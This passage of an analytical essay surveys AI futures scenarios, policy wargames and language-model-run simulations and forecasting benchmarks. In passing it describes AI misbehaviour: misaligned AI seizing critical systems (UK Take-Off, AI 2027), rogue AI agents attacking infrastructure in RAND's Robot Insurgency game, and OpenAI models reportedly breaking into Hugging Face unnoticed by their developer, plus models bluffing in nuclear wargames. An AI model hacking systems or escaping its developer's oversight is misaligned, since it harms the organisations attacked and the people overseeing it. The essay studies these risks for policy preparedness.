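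CFG then asked 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry, for comments. Their feedback changed some of the stories. The arms race story originally ended in war, but some experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so CFG wrote both endings.

CFG's *The future of AI* is a finished set of five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG arranges them by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, but says neither dimension is precisely defined.

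In *Plateau*, developers run out of good training data, AI agents remain unreliable, and investors lose interest. In 2027 a company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In one ending, the new model is only slightly better, AI shares crash, and people gradually find good uses for cheap, modest tools. In the other, the attempt works, and a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download. Outsiders remove its safeguards by December, and automated hacking overwhelms small companies and local governments. Several governments ban the publication of large models, but they can't recall the copies already online.

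The other four scenarios cover more concentrated or faster development. In *Big AI*, a few companies dominate, and either workers are left behind or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge. In *Diplomacy*, a serious incident slows development, which then either continues under careful control or speeds up again as the pause breaks down. *Arms Race* leads to war or a lasting standoff. In *Take-off*, AI automates AI research, and either people lose control or many developers around the world share the lead.

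The fork in *Plateau* depends on the result of an experiment, so a government can only prepare for both results. The fork in *AI 2027* depends on a decision, which a government can try to influence, for example by requiring a company to consult it first.

CFG also published graphs of computing power and research automation for each scenario, choosing the numbers to fit the stories. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in *Plateau* and 3.5-fold in *Take-off*. The graphs make the stories easier to compare but do not test them, whereas running Kwa's equations can produce results that the person who chose the inputs did not expect.

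### The UK government's five worlds for 2030

The UK's official scenarios are in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The Office made its first set in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. They used five axes with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. Checking every outcome against every other reduced these to 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

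The 2026 update has six axes, each scored from 1 to 5. Reviewers had noted that the old adoption axis mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs, so the Office gave job displacement a separate axis. CFG had dropped job losses because it considered them a consequence of other parameters. Both choices are reasonable, since an employment ministry has to plan for job losses whatever causes them, while CFG mainly wanted to explain how AI development itself might go. The six axes allow 15,625 combinations, but four of the update's five scenarios are revisions of old ones, and only *Augmented Growth* is new.

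| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Wide access to leading AI | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Job displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| What happens by 2030 | Progress slows after 2028 and few people lose their jobs | Downloadable models nearly match the best, and attackers outpace defenders | AI can do most remote work but people supervise it, and the economy booms | Two US companies dominate and UK unemployment reaches recession levels | A misaligned AI controls critical systems during a US–China arms race |

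The scores are relative, and a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than in 2026, so none of the five scenarios covers a future in which progress stops. The Office assumes no new UK policy, which lets each department add its own policies and see what changes.

*Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy* are useful to compare because AI is equally capable in both. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks, partly because computing power is scarce, and firms use AI mainly to produce more. In the second, most firms use AI to replace staff, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. They spend less, which cancels nearly all the growth AI would have brought. The economic model by Korinek and colleagues has no such fall in demand. A scenario writer can add this effect in one sentence, but can easily leave out how strong it is and why.

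*Take-Off* is harder to learn from. It is the only scenario with a 5 for capability, and it also has the lowest scores for security and cooperation. If a plan fails in this scenario, an official can't tell whether very capable AI, misalignment or international rivalry caused the failure. Finding out would require a sixth scenario with the same capability and better security. The Office's axes allow for such a scenario, but its set doesn't include one.

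### Comparing the four works

| | Method | Starting assumptions | Branch points | What happens | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Step-by-step forecast | Trends continue through 2026, then AI speeds up AI research | Whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 | Extinction, or lasting power for a few people | The general public, and critics willing to write alternatives |
| *AI 2040* | Step-by-step recommendation | Without a deal, superintelligence arrives in 2030 | Which plan the US chooses | A deal in 2029 delays superintelligence to 2040 | Governments and people who propose AI policies |
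| CFG | Nine yes-or-no parameters | Different for each scenario, from a shortage of data to automated AI research | One fork in each scenario | Ten endings, from cheap, useful tools to loss of control | Policymakers, especially in Europe |
| Government Office for Science | Six axes scored from 1 to 5 | No new UK policy | None within a scenario; the axes separate the five | Five worlds, from slow progress to misaligned AI in control | UK officials in every department |

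The four works are not independent. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project were among CFG's 20 experts, and CFG used *AI 2027* to set upper limits on computing power. The Office's *Take-Off* shares several details with *AI 2027*, including AI companies that pay people to record themselves doing tasks, and a fear that a small lead in AI could leave a rival country blind and defenceless. All four include a race between the US and China that makes AI more dangerous, but this agreement is weaker evidence than if four groups had arrived at the idea separately.

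### Scenario scrutiny

Writing a scenario can also test a proposal. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project asks people who propose a policy to describe, in plausible detail, how it would make the world better. Unlike scenario planning, this exercise is meant to expose weaknesses in a single plan. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own best interests.

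The team found a weakness in its own plan this way. It wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best programmers. But a robust agreement requires ways to check that the other side is complying, and much of the technology for that didn't exist. The team added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed its current policy priorities.

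It gives several other examples. Someone who wants to "beat China" to human-level AI has to say what the US would do with a one-year lead before China caught up. Someone who proposes retraining office workers has to say which jobs they would move to, and how long AI would take to learn those too. A law making companies liable for harm may prevent some reckless product launches, but it does little in September 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when OpenBrain is using a dangerous system internally and fears losing its lead.

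In the response team example, the government advertises for engineers in month 4, but AI companies pay several times as much and half the posts stay empty. In month 8, it asks the companies for working agreements. A company that is hiding how much of its research AI does has a strong reason to delay, because an agreement would let officials see inside the company. By month 18, the government has a small team with security clearances but no access to the company where the emergency begins. The earlier 2 percent threshold for building the team was based on the assumption that the team would work. The revised plan needs higher salaries and a legal right of access, and the government should seek both in month 1.

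A plan that passes this test may still be bad. The AI Futures Project compares the exercise to asking builders for a blueprint, which helps reject hopeless bids but doesn't settle who should get the contract. A small measure such as the response team needs a slightly different test, because nobody expects it to solve the whole problem. The project suggests finding a scenario in which the measure makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much one had to distort the original story to get there.

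The question about interests also has a weakness. One commenter on the article objected that political leaders often act on ego or whim, and gave US tariffs as an example. The AI Futures Project accepts that people don't always act in their own interests but wants writers to explain the exceptions. That seems right, although a whim is hard to explain convincingly in advance.

*Executive summary*, an independent summary of *AI 2040*, argues that some of the people who most need to read the scenario never will because it is so long. The AI Futures Project says that even a one-page scenario is better than none and that busy policymakers also need a short list of the main ideas.

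### Does detail mislead?

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. A reader who finds every step believable may still conclude that the whole scenario is likely. One cause is the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge events as more likely when they are easy to imagine.

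The 11 percent depends on the steps being independent, which they rarely are. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is fast, and that each of the ten steps has a probability of 95 percent if progress is fast and 65 percent if it isn't. Each step still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the probability of all ten is 0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰, or 31 percent. This is higher than 11 percent, but the story is still more likely to be wrong than right.

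A scenario can justify a plan even if only part of it comes true. If the case for a response team rests on only three of a scenario's ten independent steps, each 80 percent likely, the relevant probability is 0.8³, or 51 percent. Other paths may also lead to the same emergency. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain could lose control of Agent-4 even if China never stole Agent-2. Showing that the theft is implausible would make the exact story less likely but would do little to weaken the warning about Agent-4. By contrast, the warning would be weaker if Agent-4 reasoned in readable English.

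The AI Futures Project accepts much of the objection. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* concedes that a scenario doesn't show which details are certain or important, and that its writers may become too confident in it. It is hard to write into a story that the US nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so the team puts such information in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements. The team replies that abstract arguments leave even more confusion, and that outside reviewers can find what a writer has glossed over. Even its best guess may be unlikely, so it wants policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds, and it writes several scenarios with different starting conditions and branches.

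This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it applies less to people who read only one. The two endings of *AI 2027* share every event up to the autumn of 2027, so readers learn little from them about a world where AI improves slowly. The confusion over the modal year also suggests that many readers miss the caveats. CFG and the Office avoid part of the problem by presenting five scenarios side by side. But neither gives probabilities, so a reader may treat all five as equally likely or pick the most vivid.

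Writers could reduce the problem by giving a probability for each important step, conditional on all the earlier ones. Multiplying these would show readers how unlikely the full path is, without assuming that the steps are independent. The step with the lowest probability would be a good place to add another branch.

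## Exercises with human players

The writer of a scenario decides what everyone in it does. In a game, several people make those decisions under time pressure, with conflicting aims and without knowing everything the others know. In the small model of warning time, for example, the analyst picks how many months a company hides its progress, whereas the people playing the company have to choose whether to tell the government while they worry that a rival is about to overtake them. They may also do something the analyst never considered, such as offering officials full access in exchange for protection from spies.

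*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) explains that games vary in size. In the shortest, which take an hour or two, people are given a prompt and say what they would do. Full-scale wargames last for days and can take a year to plan. Tabletop exercises, such as those behind *AI 2027*, fall in between. Players talk through an unfolding situation, and a facilitator tells them what their choices lead to.

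### One turn of *Intelligence Rising*

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise about a race to build transformative AI. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried a free-form version in 2017 and gave it fixed rules in 2019. Two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Google and Baidu. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and some outcomes count as a loss for everyone.

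A team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power. It also advances along a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries depend on others. The tree in the online version has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is transformative AI.

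In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides how to divide its AI research. Because a team has only two actions, it has to decide which problems to ignore. Teams commit to their choices without seeing anyone else's and can keep them secret afterwards. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using the teams' scores and a good deal of judgement.

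In an invented example turn, the US team passes a law that makes companies report how much of their research AI does, and uses its second action to restrict chip exports. The American company announces a safety board, lobbies against the law and secretly puts all its research into the trial-and-error lane. China's team secretly tries to steal the American company's best model, while the Chinese company recruits researchers abroad. The facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power and rules that the theft succeeds, but tells only China's team. The American company moves up a level, and its new product causes a wave of automated fraud, a harmful side effect that the game calls a "concern". The US team can use one of its next two actions against the fraud or let it grow. Because it doesn't know about the theft, it may well do nothing about security.

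### Forty-three games in four years

Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. In the preprint of the same study, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) list twelve recurring patterns. Companies generally raced each other, and they stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Teams split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Fighting over Taiwan sometimes disrupted the chip supply, which slowed progress but didn't stop it.

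Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Governments usually had to impose it, through nationalisation in China or partnerships with companies in the United States. Teams often deceived each other even after signing an agreement. The exercises left the facilitators more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

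The behaviour of the company teams is the most interesting of these results, because many of the players already knew the risks. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. If such players neglect safety when they run a company, competition is probably a large part of the reason. But the designers set the conditions for winning, which may put more or less pressure on players than a real company faces.

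The results about governments are weaker evidence. The facilitators found that government policy was slow and mostly reactive, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. A passive government falls behind because of the rules, so the game only tests whether players anticipate this. They mostly didn't, and even when they planned ahead, they often didn't plan far enough. Judging whether real governments would keep up requires other evidence, such as how long past technology laws took to pass.

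The facilitators also found that elections kept disrupting the US team's plans, and that China's team was generally more consistent and rational about reducing risk. Eight of the games were fully remote. Twenty-eight of the other 35 took place in Britain or the United States and none took place in China, so this pattern may mainly reflect how people in Western AI circles imagine Chinese leaders. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, which could exaggerate how much elections matter.

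Much of this relies on the facilitators' memory, since they filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also helped design the game, compared notes throughout and co-wrote the study. They acknowledge all of this, and a fourth author, who had run none of the games, led the sessions in which they collected their observations.

### RAND's *Infinite Potential* series

RAND uses a shorter format so that many different groups can play the same crisis. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation, and discuss how to respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They then learn how the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and discuss it again. RAND wants to find out what the players are unsure about, which response capabilities they lack and which plans they wish someone had already written.

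Girven, one of the researchers behind the series, counted 52 games across nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds. The subjects vary widely. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games in which 119 players dealt with a pandemic that followed the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

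*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, November 2026) reports on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, companies and civil society. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In both, advanced AI badly disrupts the economy, and players must get through a period when public trust, economic stability and control of the technology might all collapse. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers so quickly that existing safety nets would fail. RAND concludes that the disruption could happen too fast for any of the government's current tools to handle.

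The players' warning is poor evidence about how fast jobs will disappear, because the scenarios already assumed severe disruption. It is better evidence about the safety net, and officials can use an economic model to help check it. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, unemployment reaches about three times its level without AI. The labour ministry could find out whether its offices could process three times as many claims, and how long the money would last.

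In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on interviews, a literature review and observations from five RAND exercises. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of AI in time, because private firms do most of the leading research and much of the impact falls outside the state's direct control. In some cases, companies and civil society groups could make up for what governments fail to do.

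### A cyberattack without a culprit

An earlier report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), shows in more detail how players make decisions. It describes four games in which players took the roles of the president's most senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems across the United States. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

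Every group argued about who was responsible, because the answer determined what to do about China. If China had attacked, players considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted an international coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and immediate work with China to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. A country can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players wanted much faster ways to trace AI attacks. Meanwhile, they looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

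All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it. Private companies make and run these machines, many of which are imported, and players didn't know how officials would get the companies to switch off some systems and leave others running. They also didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

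Players also found no plan for tracking down compromised systems and no back channel to China for this kind of emergency. Ideas for attacking the AI ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and their members disagreed about whether citizens should destroy dangerous machines themselves. The second turn comes one week after the first, so a response team that takes eighteen months to build would be no help if the government started on it after the first turn.

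The four games had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In the third game, only one of the twelve players came from government. A serving official might know of a secret shutdown plan when analysts report that none exists, or might know that a published plan is useless. RAND's staff also influenced the results. They wrote the options that players discussed, and their notetakers recorded both the needs that players stated and those that a conversation seemed to imply.

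Another weakness is that players gave up nothing by asking for more, so they had little reason to leave out anything they might need in a disaster. RAND's plans for later games could partly fix this, since some groups may start with the ability to trace the attack, or with a finished response plan to criticise. If groups that can trace the attack handle the crisis no better than groups that can't, the government should probably spend its money on something other than tracing.

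### Finding gaps and estimating probabilities

In the second turn of *Robot Insurgency*, all the groups recommended responses that would need close coordination with companies, other countries and the public. Only one group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks needed for this. One such remark is enough to be useful, because officials can check outside the game whether the government has a way to communicate that would survive such an attack. They can also check whether a plan is missing or a legal power is unclear.

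More games make it more likely that someone will notice a given gap. If each group has a one-in-four chance of spotting the communications problem, the probability that at least one group spots it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 percent, with four games and 94 percent with ten. This is a good argument for RAND's short format. But the calculation assumes that the groups' chances are independent, and people with the same training and friends may all miss the same thing.

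Running more games would not show how likely the crisis is, because AI agents were behind the attack in all four games only because RAND wrote the scenario that way.

Players' choices aren't fixed in advance, but counting them is still weak evidence of what real governments would do. All four groups wanted to cooperate with China against the rogue AI. Even if the groups were a random sample of future governments, which they weren't, this result would be compatible with a true cooperation rate as low as 47 percent, because at that rate all four would still choose cooperation about 5 percent of the time. The players also knew that the exercise would end after two hours and that their decisions about China would have no real consequences.

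*Intelligence Rising* has an open ending, and the facilitator decides how safe a team's most advanced AI turns out to be. The three facilitators handled such decisions somewhat differently. A count of the games that end in catastrophe would therefore partly measure the facilitators' beliefs about AI safety. Language models can play the same roles thousands of times, but playing more games would not remove this problem.

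### AI companies rehearse the day after

In June 2024, US officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants said such an attack would need a different response from an ordinary hack.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios of a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness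 exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The planning includes a search for worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The planners assume that Democrats will try to shut down AI quickly and will struggle, because anyone can already download many capable models and a slowdown in AI construction could hurt a fragile economy. The companies want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

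This purpose differs from RAND's. The *Robot Insurgency* players tried to end the crisis, whereas the executives seem at least as concerned with what happens to their companies afterwards. Curi gives no rules, players or results, so outsiders can't use these exercises to find missing plans. A government could get more from a joint game with AI companies. The response team in the earlier example needs working agreements with these companies, and it could ask each one to play through an emergency before signing. Both sides would learn who has the authority to switch off a model outside working hours.

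### Lawson's criticism

Five days after Curi's report, Lawson (2026) argued in *The Day After 2* that the companies were repeating a script that had failed in cybersecurity for thirty years. In this script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens it into acting first. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the threat.

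Lawson traces the phrase "the day after" to a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND turned the idea into a planning method in the early 1990s and used it for a series of cyber wargames. In the scenario of a 1996 RAND study, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important and that some researchers are making wargames more rigorous, but objects that a company's exercise can also be marketing, a story the company wants Congress to hear.

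Much of this description fits *Robot Insurgency*. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that RAND's older method inspired the series, the crisis is a cyberattack on infrastructure, and players in some games worried about panic. The Iranian example is a weak objection, because a scenario isn't a forecast and one war can't refute it. The thirty years without a cyber-catastrophe are a better argument. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude rule for events that have never happened, puts the chance of a first one next year at (0 + 1)/(30 + 2), or about 3 percent, far below what people in the industry seem to expect.

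One reply is that the past thirty years are a poor guide because the attackers were human. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites reports that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, and that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. A break-in at one company is far less serious than a national blackout, but OpenAI's failure to notice what its own agents were doing closely resembles the attribution problem that the *Robot Insurgency* players struggled with a year earlier.

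A better reply is that cheap preparation can be worthwhile even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Girven describes the aim of RAND's games as preparedness, not prediction. The response team was worth its cost at any probability above 2 percent, and the rate implied by thirty quiet years is already higher than that. This argument justifies written plans, contact lists and a small team, but not manual backups for every power station and water system. Those cost so much that their value depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which can't be estimated from a game.

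It also doesn't answer Lawson's charge against the companies. RAND publishes its scenarios and its players' backgrounds, so a sceptic can check whether a gap is real. Executives who keep their exercises private but present the conclusions to Congress are asking lawmakers to trust them on a question where they have a lot of money at stake.

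## Scenarios simulated by language models

A tabletop exercise needs many people and an experienced facilitator, so researchers can seldom run the same crisis more than a few dozen times. Language models can play every part, including the facilitator's, and repeat the crisis as often as the analyst's budget allows. The analyst can also change one decision and rerun everything after it, whereas human players would remember the first attempt. How useful the results are depends on whether simulated players behave like real ones, and even more on how well the model predicts the consequences of their decisions.

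### Forethought's design

In February, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) set out a plan for such a tool. It has roughly six steps:

1. The user describes a situation and a proposed action, and the tool asks about details the user left open. Officials considering the response team might fix the number of leading AI companies but let the companies' secrecy vary from run to run.
2. The tool identifies the main actors, such as the companies, a ministry and a rival state, and background forces such as the supply of chips. It researches them where necessary.
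3. The simulation moves forward in time, and language models decide what each actor does.
4. A "game master" model judges what these decisions and the background forces lead to. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the story ends.
5. The tool runs the whole scenario hundreds of times.
6. An automated research process searches the runs for common outcomes and turning points, and the user can ask what would happen if something changed.

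Forethought would also like the tool to include mathematical models. For example, Kwa's equations could determine how fast AI research advances in the simulation, while language models play the ministers.

Suppose the officials run their scenario 400 times, and in 120 runs (30 percent) an emergency comes before the government can handle it. In 100 of the 400 runs, a company tells officials early that AI does most of its research. Only 10 of those runs end badly, compared with 110 of the other 300. Early disclosure may be a turning point, or companies may disclose only when they aren't in a close race, and the race may be the real cause. The analyst can test this in a simulation, though not with real events, by going back to the moment of decision in every run, making the company disclose, and continuing the story. If 60 runs now end badly instead of 120, disclosure halves the risk, at least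 in the simulated world.

### From Polyscene to policy simulators

Developers have since built parts of this design, though not always with language models. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) uses a logic solver to find scenarios with different endings. The user lists the facts of the starting situation, the events that could happen, what each event requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The solver then searches every sequence of events up to a set length. It rejects sequences that contain contradictions, include actions taken for no reason, change nothing the user cares about, or end as the user already expected. Polyscene returns one story for each remaining ending.

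Abdelwahed and co-authors illustrate the method with a simplified version of Shell's oil problem. The endings differ in whether the oil producers stay united and whether war breaks out. With at most three events, there are two scenarios. In one, war leads to an embargo, and in the other, the producers split and the importing economy grows. Allowing a fourth event adds an ending with both a war and a split.

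Abdelwahed and colleagues also gave Polyscene the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021. It found eight scenarios of up to five events each. Across these scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that actually went to war over the next five years. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2 percent of the time (5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13). But openly hostile countries are easy to pick out, and the system was published after the wars, so hindsight may have influenced its rules. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

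Polyscene assigns no probabilities to its scenarios and treats them all as equally plausible. It would fit best at the beginning of Forethought's process, where it could supply a varied set of situations for language models to play out.

Explore Policy, a simulator of AI policy proposed by Jonas, Echo and colleagues, is still mainly a plan. Its announcement includes sample results, such as a 32 percent fall in a "social cohesion index" in a very unequal society, and states that no real simulation produced them. An untested simulator would produce equally precise figures, so precision alone is not evidence that its results are accurate.

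### Do simulated players behave like people?

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with students in US MBA programmes. The students had taken part in four simulations, about the Middle East, the US–China trade war and Taiwan, the Arctic, and an American wildfire. Each group played one country or organisation, and in each round it chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models got the same briefings and menus.

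In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 percent (Grok) to 54 percent (Gemini) of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time, so by the second round the models did about as well as chance. This is a bad sign for scenarios that run for many steps, though not a conclusive one, because a second group of students might also have disagreed with the first, and students are a poor substitute for ministers. Agreement was highest in the wildfire scenario and lowest in the Arctic one, which is more like a race to build transformative AI because states compete in it.

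The models in this study mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and reasoned little about how to beat an opponent. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found almost the opposite. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and separately chose its actual move, so it could bluff, and the models often did. None ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly.

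Small changes in the set-up, such as adding a deadline, also changed who won. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against the other models when there was no deadline but won 75 percent when there was one. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third with one. An analyst who adds a deadline to make a scenario more exciting could therefore reverse its result without learning anything about real governments.

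Payne's games had no human players, and Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and co-authors in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis, and very sensitive to how the researchers framed it. Those models are now old, but *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also avoids claiming that its models behave like human leaders.

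Language models playing in these games, like human players, are more useful for finding moves that an analyst overlooked than for estimating how often real governments would make them.

### How consistent is the game master?

Wargamers have long known that the person who judges the moves has a great deal of power. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist, calls this person the dominant player. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tests what happens when an AI judges the moves.

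The test used an exercise about the Hugging Face break-in. Seven roles, including the AI lab, the investigators and a regulator, followed a fixed script, so their 378 actions stayed the same whoever judged them. For each action, the player states its chance of success and lists arguments for and against. The judge turns these into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the original die rolls and had different judges rule on the same actions.

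For example, the exercise's rulebook converts a stated 60 percent chance into a target of 9. If the player lists two more arguments for the action than against it, the rulebook adds 2 to the roll. A roll of 10 then counts as 12, and the action succeeds. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to choose, it set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

| Share of outcomes that changed | Judge adjusts the rulebook's ruling | Judge decides freely |
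|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 judges again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro judges again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces Opus 5 | 7.9% | 17.5% |

When a model judged without set rules, its repeated judgements differed from each other almost as often as they differed from those of a model from another company. Forethought's game master would make similar judgements, so its developers could make it much more consistent by giving it rules to start from.

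Consistent rulings can still be wrong. The rulebook in this exercise always gives the same ruling, but its bonuses raised the average chance of success from the 58.5 percent players stated to 74.3 percent. Epstein did not test which figure was more realistic. The nine games are also too few to establish the smaller differences between judges.

The total number of successful actions hides many of the changes in rulings. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 rulings, but the total rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the reversals cancelled out. It matters which actions succeed in a scenario, since a successful theft and a failed inspection lead to a different future than the reverse. One of the exercise's four published findings rested on 15 rulings, and how often it appeared changed every time a model judged the games again.

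### Why more runs don't remove bias

Running a scenario more times reduces random error but not bias. If 30 percent of 400 runs end badly, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or about 2.3 percentage points, so chance alone could explain a result about 4.5 points too high or too low. Suppose the true figure is 20 percent, and the result is too high because the game master consistently makes emergencies too likely. Running the scenario 40,000 times would cut the standard error to 0.23 points, but the bias would still be 10 points. The typical total error, √(10² + 2.3²), would fall only from 10.3 to 10.0 points. With a bias this large, the random error is smaller than the bias after only 22 runs.

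Errors of this size are realistic. When they judged freely, Opus 5 gave the actions in Epstein's exercise an average 77 percent chance of success and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 67 percent. These averages differ by 10 points, so at least one model was wrong by about 5 points or more. Such errors also compound over time. If a bad outcome requires five independent actions to succeed, its probability is 27 percent at Opus's rate (0.77⁵) and 14 percent at Gemini's.

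Comparing two policies can remove some of the bias. If the game master adds 10 points of risk whether or not the government has a response team, the difference between the two sets of runs is still correct. The difference will be wrong if the bias concerns the team itself, for instance because the model was trained on many stories in which government agencies are useless. Officials could test for this by prompting the game master to treat the team as very effective, then as hopeless, and checking whether this changes which policy does better.

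Using several models as a panel helps only if they make different mistakes. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. They agreed on the most likely result in 92 percent of matches, and none was more accurate than the betting market. Some of this agreement arises because football matches often have an obvious favourite. But a panel that nearly always agrees adds little to a single model, and its agreement is weak evidence that its forecasts are right.

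### AI forecasters and skilled humans

Forethought expects better AI forecasting to improve the game master's rulings, and AI forecasters have improved quickly. Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question on Metaculus's scoring scale. By spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament, including first. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing bots.

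Several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench by July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are therefore being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

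Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price after allowing for the number of tests. A system could therefore do well on the market questions mostly by copying the price.

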